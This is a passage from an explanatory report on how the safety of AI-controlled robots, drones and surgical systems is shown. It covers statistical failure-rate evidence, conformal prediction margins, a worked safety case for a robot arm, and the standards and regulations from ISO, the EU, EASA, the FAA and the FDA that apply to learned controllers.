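For 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per million hours, b + t₀ must be about 3 million hours. If the earlier evidence (b) is equivalent to 2 million hours, 1 million hours of testing (t₀) are enough. But two thirds of the total then comes from b, and someone who accepts only 500,000 hours of earlier evidence would require 2.5 million hours of testing.

A good record with similar products is useful evidence, but weaker than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful projects this is 6/7, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that the next product misses its target.

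Doubt about the argument for a failure rate can matter more than the rate itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts should state their confidence in a claim formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a guard misses at most 1 unsafe action in 100,000. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the guard misses every unsafe action. The average probability of a miss is then up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100. That worst case is usually too pessimistic, but the expert needs evidence to rule it out.

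Robot researchers can also get prior evidence from simulation. Badithela and colleagues used a video model to predict how well several policies would fold a towel, and its predictions agreed closely with the real ranking (a correlation of 0.89). Using the predictions reduced the number of real trials from 204 to 195, or about 4%. Their non-Bayesian method, AnyRank, uses predictions only to decide how to share out the permitted error, so poor predictions can lead to extra trials but cannot invalidate the result. A Bayesian argument can reduce the number of trials by more, but it lacks this protection because an overconfident prior directly lowers the estimated failure rate.

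### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a way to put an upper bound on an error without knowing its probability distribution. Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be in one second. An engineer records 99 predictions and measures the error of each as its distance from the person's actual position. The next error then has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99 errors.

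The proof assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors (99 old and one new) is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 95. The predictor can be a neural network of any size, and it can predict poorly, but the limit will then be larger.

The planner adds the limit to its minimum distance. If the 95th smallest error is 18 cm and the robot must stay 50 cm from a person, the planner keeps the robot 68 cm from the person's predicted position. When the prediction error is at most 18 cm, the real distance is at least 50 cm. A larger error doesn't necessarily bring the robot within 50 cm of the person, since the person may have moved away from it.

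The 95% is an average over many possible sets of calibration data. By chance, about 1 in 20 sets of 99 errors would give a limit that covers less than 91% of future errors. The guarantee applies to a single prediction, which has up to a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, so a robot that makes ten predictions a second would exceed it within seconds. Engineers can avoid this by recording only the largest error in each complete run. If they do this for 99 runs and set the limit at the 95th smallest recorded value, it has at least a 95% chance of covering every prediction in the next run.

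Even so, one run in 20 may exceed the limit, which is far too many when people are nearby. For a limit with a failure probability of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration errors, because the chance that a new error is larger than all of them must be at most δ. A one-in-a-million limit therefore needs at least 999,999 errors, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest of them. The zero-failure formula has the same problem. Conformal prediction can set a sensible everyday margin from a morning's data, but it cannot show from so little data that dangerous errors are extremely rare.

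People who react to the robot also break the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the engineer records the 99 errors while the robot moves slowly and keeps well away from everyone. With an 18 cm margin, the planner takes the robot closer to people, who step aside or hesitate. Their movements become harder to predict, and the errors may grow to 30 cm. The new error no longer comes from the same conditions as the old ones, so the 95% guarantee is lost. If the engineer records new errors and changes the margin, the robot's behaviour changes again, and people's reactions may change too.

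*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) accounts for the robot's effect on people by planning a path, simulating how people would respond to it, calculating a new margin from the simulated errors, and planning again. The margin's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated pedestrians match real ones.

The software can also adjust the margin during operation, for example by widening it 9.5 cm after every miss and narrowing it 0.5 cm after every success. These changes balance when 5% of predictions miss, so the long-run miss rate settles near 5% even if people's behaviour changes. But the software keeps narrowing the margin until misses occur, and several may come in a row just after people change how they move. An engineer who uses this method near people should set a fixed minimum margin.

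## What standards bodies and regulators accept as evidence

Proofs, hardware trials and statistical margins each support part of the claim that a machine is safe, and somebody has to judge whether they are sufficient together. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides this main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British nuclear regulators have long required safety cases, and offshore regulators adopted them after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Most robot makers instead have to produce a risk assessment and a technical file, which contain much of the same material but may not connect it into an argument.

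### A safety case for one robot arm

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm with a learned planner to pick brackets at a bench where people also work. The main claim is that the arm will never press on or strike a worker's hand with more than 140 newtons, the limit for sustained contact. The arm has an effective mass of 10 kg and moves at up to 1 metre per second. A laser scanner covers the floor around it, and a separate safety controller slows the arm to 0.15 metres per second while anyone is within 73 cm, the separation distance calculated earlier for this speed.

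| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A hand can take 140 newtons without injury | Measurements on volunteers | The contacts were blunt, but a bracket has edges |
| At 0.15 metres per second, the impact stays below 140 newtons | The contact formula, which gives 130 newtons, and force measurements on the installed arm | The effective mass changes with the arm's posture |
| After contact, the arm does not push harder | Tests of its force-limiting function | The function may react too slowly when the arm is stiff |
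| The scanner detects anyone who comes within 73 cm | The scanner's certificate and walking tests at the bench | A stack of pallets can hide a person's legs |
| The arm slows down in time | Stopping tests with the heaviest load | Brakes wear |
| The planner cannot raise the speed limit or disable the scanner | Circuit diagrams, code review and tests with deliberately bad commands | A later software update may create a connection |

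As with the proofs about guards, the factory can retrain the planner without rewriting the argument, as long as the last row remains true.

The second row has very little margin. If the effective mass in some posture is 12 kg instead of 10, the formula gives 142 newtons and the claim fails. The engineers therefore need to measure the force in the postures the arm uses, or set a lower speed.

The scanner is probably the weakest link. If pallets hide a worker's legs from it, the arm keeps moving at 1 metre per second and, by the same formula, would hit a hand on the bench with a peak force of about 866 newtons, six times the limit. The scanner's certificate is good evidence that it detects what is in its line of sight. Whether pallets block its view depends on the factory, so evidence for that has to come from floor markings, inspections or a second scanner on the other side.

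A rough calculation shows why the least certain sub-claim deserves most of the effort. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of each of five sub-claims and 90% sure of the sixth, which concerns the scanner. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 15%. Halving the doubt about each of the first five would reduce this upper limit to 12.5%, while halving the doubt about the scanner alone would reduce it to 10%.

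The usual objection to safety cases is that the company that wants approval also writes the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer assigned to look for counter-evidence reduces the risk of missing a danger in this way.

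### Factory robots under ISO 10218

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. Roberta Nelson Shea, who works for the robot maker Universal Robots, led the expert group that revised the standard. According to her *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She expected the older edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, and every robot manufacturer to have changes to make before then to meet the new one.

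Stating a safety function explicitly gives a certifier something definite to test. For a speed limit, the manufacturer has to specify what the function monitors, what it does when the robot exceeds the limit, and how reliably it works. This makes robots easier to compare, but it doesn't necessarily make them safer. Nelson Shea cites a new requirement for a safety factor in lifting, and says she knows of no problem caused by its absence.

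The new edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for robots too small and weak to do much harm, so a failure of their controls matters less. The larger arms that most factories use belong in Class II. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists different functional-safety requirements for each class and a test that measures the maximum force of a Class I robot.

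ISO 10218 now contains the rules from ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work beside people, including the contact limits. The rules apply to the whole application, which consists of the arm, the tool on its end, the workpiece, the intended use and the task program. The same arm may be acceptable with a rubber gripper and a cardboard box but not with a screwdriver.

This definition is hard to apply to learned planners. A programmed arm has one task program, which an assessor can read. A vision-language-action model takes written instructions, so a worker could ask an arm to pass a knife when the factory had assessed it only for handling boxes. The factory would need to restrict the instructions and objects that the robot accepts, or assess the most dangerous combination of the two. Restricting them is cheaper but removes some of the flexibility that makes a learned planner worth buying.

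Factories that assemble their own robot cells must also follow Part 2, although Nelson Shea warns that many don't realise it. A US standard for mobile robots also requires a risk assessment of each site, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The article describes a 2018 accident in a New Jersey warehouse, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot was working normally, and limits on its speed or force would not have addressed the hazard from the can's contents.

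Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes surgical and healthcare robots, consumer robots, remotely steered arms, and military, undersea and space robots. It can apply to an arm on a moving base, but ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of the base's movement. In its proposal for a separate standard on balancing robots, ISO notes that the standard for driverless trucks also excludes them, and that the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

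### Robots that have to balance

That separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that could fall over without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at a US automation trade association, says the project was approved in May 2025 and should lead to publication around May 2028. She calls three years fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

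ISO listed the document in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage, and it still has to go through a wider vote by national standards bodies. As of December 2026, a factory that wants people to work next to a walking humanoid therefore has no published standard covering the risk of the robot falling on them.

The first part will cover only the robot, and a second part, on how to install it safely, will follow. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, hospitals and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A company might therefore test a humanoid by remote control and not come under the standard until the robot starts to walk by itself.

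Without a standard, a company can still argue that its humanoid is safe, using evidence such as the Siemens stopping tests on the Unitree G1. But one company may measure falls after a power cut on a flat floor and another after a push on a ramp, so a buyer can't compare the results. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and far fewer concerned standards.

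### AI in functional safety

Functional-safety standards were written for hardware that breaks and for software that follows written requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report, TR 5469, on what changes when a system uses AI. ISO/IEC (2024) distinguish three uses:

- AI performs part of a safety function, such as a network that detects a worker and triggers a stop.
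- A conventional safety function protects people from a machine that AI controls, as in the safety case above.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to generate test cases.

The second use fits existing standards best, because the safety function contains no AI. For the first, the report discusses the technology's properties and risks and the available methods. As a technical report it sets no requirements, so a certifier can use it to decide what to ask but can't certify a product as compliant with it.

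A stricter document, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part sets requirements for the same three uses, to apply together with the ordinary functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for that part from the German standards institute DIN. The third part will contain worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed a committee vote on it on 11 April 2026. These examples may be the most useful part, because a requirement for "representative" training data is hard to interpret without knowing how much data a certifier accepted for a particular person detector.

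### European machinery law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The wording clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights the manufacturer freezes before sale, which is how most companies would want to sell one.

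The EU's AI Act created a second set of rules for some of the same products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, under the Act's original version, the maker of an AI safety component for a machine could have had to comply with both sets of rules. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements.

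The Omnibus moves those requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add equivalent ones there, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). They will cover risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and reports of serious incidents after sale. Incident reports could help fill the gap in accident records if they identify the software that was in control at the time.

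These requirements apply to AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a regulated machine. They would probably cover a person detector that triggers a stop, but might not cover a planner behind a conventional guard. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, besides any engineering ones, to keep AI out of their safety functions.

| Date | What applies to machines with AI in a safety function |
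|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements |
| By 2 August 2028 | Specific requirements for high-risk AI, added to the Machinery Regulation |

For about 18 months, manufacturers will have to meet the general requirements without the specific ones. In the meantime, they may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, but the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex cites delays to those standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk body, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI either. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science, which in practice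 means research like that covered here.

The Omnibus may have reduced duplicate paperwork without reducing protection, but EUROGIP notes that this depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus also lets EU countries permit tests of such systems in real working conditions, under national frameworks with safeguards. These tests could produce some of the evidence needed under the future requirements.

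### Runtime assurance and machine learning in aircraft

ASTM F3269, from the American standards organisation ASTM International, covers the kind of guard described earlier for aircraft with a function too complex to certify by ordinary methods. The developer surrounds that function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and needs conventional evidence only for these parts and the data they receive.

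Much of the evidence is about timing. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second, must stay inside a permitted area, and has a recovery function that needs 4 seconds to turn it around. The drone may cover 60 metres in that time. If the monitor checks the position once a second, the drone can travel another 15 metres before the check, and a position error of 5 metres brings the total to 80. The monitor therefore has to switch to the recovery function at least 80 metres from the edge, and the developer has to support each figure with tests.

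F3269 describes how to build a guard, but the developer must choose the right limits. A guard built to the standard also can't compensate for bad data, such as the false altitude readings at Pendleton. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a way to meet a rule.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing requirements for the learned function itself. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. At level 0 the AI only gathers and analyses information, at level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A delivery drone that plans its own route would be at level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a person supervises it.

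The applicant must state the conditions in which the system will operate and show that its data represent them. For a delivery drone in Arizona, those conditions should include dust, which disturbed the MK30's altitude readings. The applicant must also show that the network performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances, and explain how the operator will notice a drop in performance in service. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust the output too much or too little.

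These requirements are still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as the first of two proposals, with a second to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The first set covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves out reinforcement learning. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and level 3. A company that wants to fly a drone with a policy trained by reinforcement learning can therefore see what EASA is likely to require, but can't yet design to a final specification.

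### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Operators who want to fly beyond sight need a waiver or an exemption, and companies that deliver packages for payment also need an air-carrier certificate. The FAA examines each case separately, so it can consider a particular drone over a particular town, but the evidence behind different approvals is hard to compare.

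In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requirements for certified operators, remote identification, and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. Manufacturers could declare that a drone meets consensus standards accepted by the FAA, without the full certification that an airliner needs. Standards such as ASTM F3269 would therefore become more important if the FAA accepts them.

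The final rule has missed several target dates. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that it was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before a deadline set by Congress. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) reports that a transport department official told an industry audience in July that the published proposal was "very much what's coming". He also said that the department had taken extra time to avoid tying the rule to one technology. Keller Cliffton, head of the delivery company Zipline, said at the same event that regulatory uncertainty drives investors away.

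The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule is which aircraft must give way. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the first-round comments concerned this question, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026).

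The rule would make a drone's task easier, because receiving a broadcast position is much simpler than finding an aircraft in a camera image. But it relies on the other pilot seeing the drone in time. Suppose an aeroplane at 50 metres per second and a drone at 30 fly straight towards each other. To have 10 seconds to react, the pilot must spot the drone at 800 metres, where a drone 1.5 metres wide looks about a fifth as wide as the full moon. Pilots will often miss something that small. Evidence for the rule should include either trials of how early pilots see drones or proof that the drones can detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

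### Surgical robots and the FDA

The FDA clears most surgical robots by comparison with an earlier device, under a procedure called 510(k). The company has to show that the new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. Any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Depending on the device, bench tests and animal trials may be enough, without a trial on patients.

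Comparing a new device with an earlier one works reasonably well for a new version of a robot that a surgeon steers, but it is harder to apply to software that decides where to cut. A company could argue that the instruments and the operation are the same, but an earlier device on which the surgeon made every decision provides no evidence about the software's decisions. A system such as SRT-H would probably have to take one of the FDA's routes for devices without a suitable predecessor, and the riskiest of these devices usually need clinical trials.

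Comparing each new device only with the previous one can also let performance decline over several generations. Suppose each device may be up to 2 percentage points worse than its predecessor in its trial, because smaller differences are too expensive to rule out. After five generations, the latest device could be 10 points worse than the first, even though every device passed its trial. Comparing each new device with the original as well would prevent this.

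Updating learned software is a further problem because a company normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what harm they could cause. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

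For a navigation system that labels the carotid artery in a patient's scan, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on new scans, provided that the new version finds the artery in all 300 test scans. By the zero-failure formula, that result would support a miss rate of at most 1%. This may be acceptable for a label that the surgeon checks, but it is far too high for an instrument that moves by itself. Reusing the same 300 scans for every update would also weaken the evidence each time, because developers will tend to keep the versions that happen to do well on those scans.

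A change plan makes updates more predictable, but it can detect only the problems its tests cover. For a surgical system, the plan should therefore include tests of functions that the update isn't supposed to affect, such as displaying the instruments' position.

IEC 80601-2-77, the international standard for robotic surgical equipment, adds to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. Manufacturers have to identify the device's essential performance, meaning any performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, and show that no single fault leads to such a risk. For a surgeon-steered robot, essential performance might be how closely the instrument follows the surgeon's hand. Disconnecting a sensor or stalling a motor is a good test of the hardware, but it doesn't show whether an AI control policy would clip the wrong duct when every component works.

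A company could also limit the intended use to exclude patients whose bile duct and artery cross, since the training data for SRT-H left out such cases. Surgeons would then have to recognise the crossing before the robot starts, and the company would need evidence that they do so reliably when they expect the robot to do the work.

### Whether AI may perform a safety function

Most engineers accept a learned planner behind a conventional guard. They disagree about whether a trained network may be part of the guard.

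EHS Today argues that AI hazard detection has no true fail-safe, since nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. It says a safety system should follow "defined, verifiable logic" and keep working when the navigation software misreads a scene. EHS Today accepts AI for choosing routes and avoiding congestion but calls for a separate system to monitor distance and speed and to stop the robot.

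Supporters of learned safety functions answer that a laser scanner can detect an object but can't tell a worker from a trolley, or a worker who is leaving from one who is about to reach in, so the robot stops more often than it needs to. In Mint's report from a robotics trade fair, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia argues that the "safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Nvidia's new system for humanoids interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it continue. Samuel Reeves, the head of Fort Robotics, wants robots to receive data on a person's position and pose that is reliable enough for safety decisions.

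The two sides are closer than this suggests. They disagree mainly about networks that can cancel a certified scanner's stops, because failing to recognise a person can then lead directly to an injury. A network that can only add stops can't make the scanner less safe, because the scanner still stops the robot if the network misses someone.

Suppose that in one hour 50 trolleys and 10 people enter the zone around a robot arm, and that the scanner stops the arm for 10 seconds each time. The trolleys would stop the arm for 500 seconds, or 14% of the working time. A network that recognises trolleys could avoid these stops. But if it mistakes 1 person in 10,000 for a trolley, the arm would keep moving towards somebody about once every 1,000 hours. The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the network would have to miss at most 1 person in 10 million. Showing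 this with 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters with people without a miss.

Requiring two different sensors to agree before the arm carries on can reduce the number of test encounters needed. If a camera and a thermal sensor each missed 1 person in 3,200 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person about once in 10 million encounters. Testing each sensor separately would then take fewer than 10,000 encounters. This works only if the errors are independent, and a person behind a sheet of glass in a hot workshop might be hard for both sensors to detect.

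A safety-certified chip can detect a fault in its own calculations and stop the robot. This is useful, but a neural network can fail to recognise a person in reflective gloves even when the chip runs it correctly.

Marketing can blur the distinction. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its fenceless arm, which it says uses "Physical AI", had received certification to ISO 10218-1 and to performance level d. The press release describes range-based detection of moving objects, which may not need a trained network, and doesn't explain which part of the safety function, if any, is learned. The certificate could therefore support either side. It also covers only the robot, not a finished application. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the arm would cross its 90 cm reach in 0.09 seconds. How fast it may move near a person depends on the tool, the task and how quickly the arm detects the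 person.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips for its safety system, Fort Robotics sells controllers and software, and Mantis Robotics promotes its detection technology as a basis for future humanoids. Makers of conventional scanners and safety controllers benefit if every robot needs these devices, and established robot makers benefit if newcomers must meet rules that existing products already satisfy. Most of the roughly 160 members of the group that revised ISO 10218 come from industry. Their knowledge is hard to replace, but their ties to industry are a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

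Advocates of a ban on AI in safety functions would need to show that conventional sensors detect people in the situations where injuries happen, including when a hand reaches over a scanner's beam. They would also need to show that frequent stops don't lead workers to bypass the sensors. Accident records rarely contain either kind of information.

If a trained network keeps a walking robot balanced while it stops, AI is part of the safety function. The alternatives are to use conventional balancing software for the stop or to keep people far enough away that a fall can't reach them.

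Supporters of learned perception need a miss rate for people the network has never encountered, in clothing, postures and lighting that differ from its training data, measured again after each update. They could collect much of this data without putting anyone at risk by running the network alongside a certified scanner that stays in control. Each time the scanner stops the robot, the software records whether the network would have cancelled the stop, and a person later checks the video. At 1,000 workplaces with 10 encounters an hour each, collecting 30 million encounters would take 125 days of continuous operation. The result would still somewhat understate the danger, since people may walk closer to a robot once it no longer stops for every trolley.
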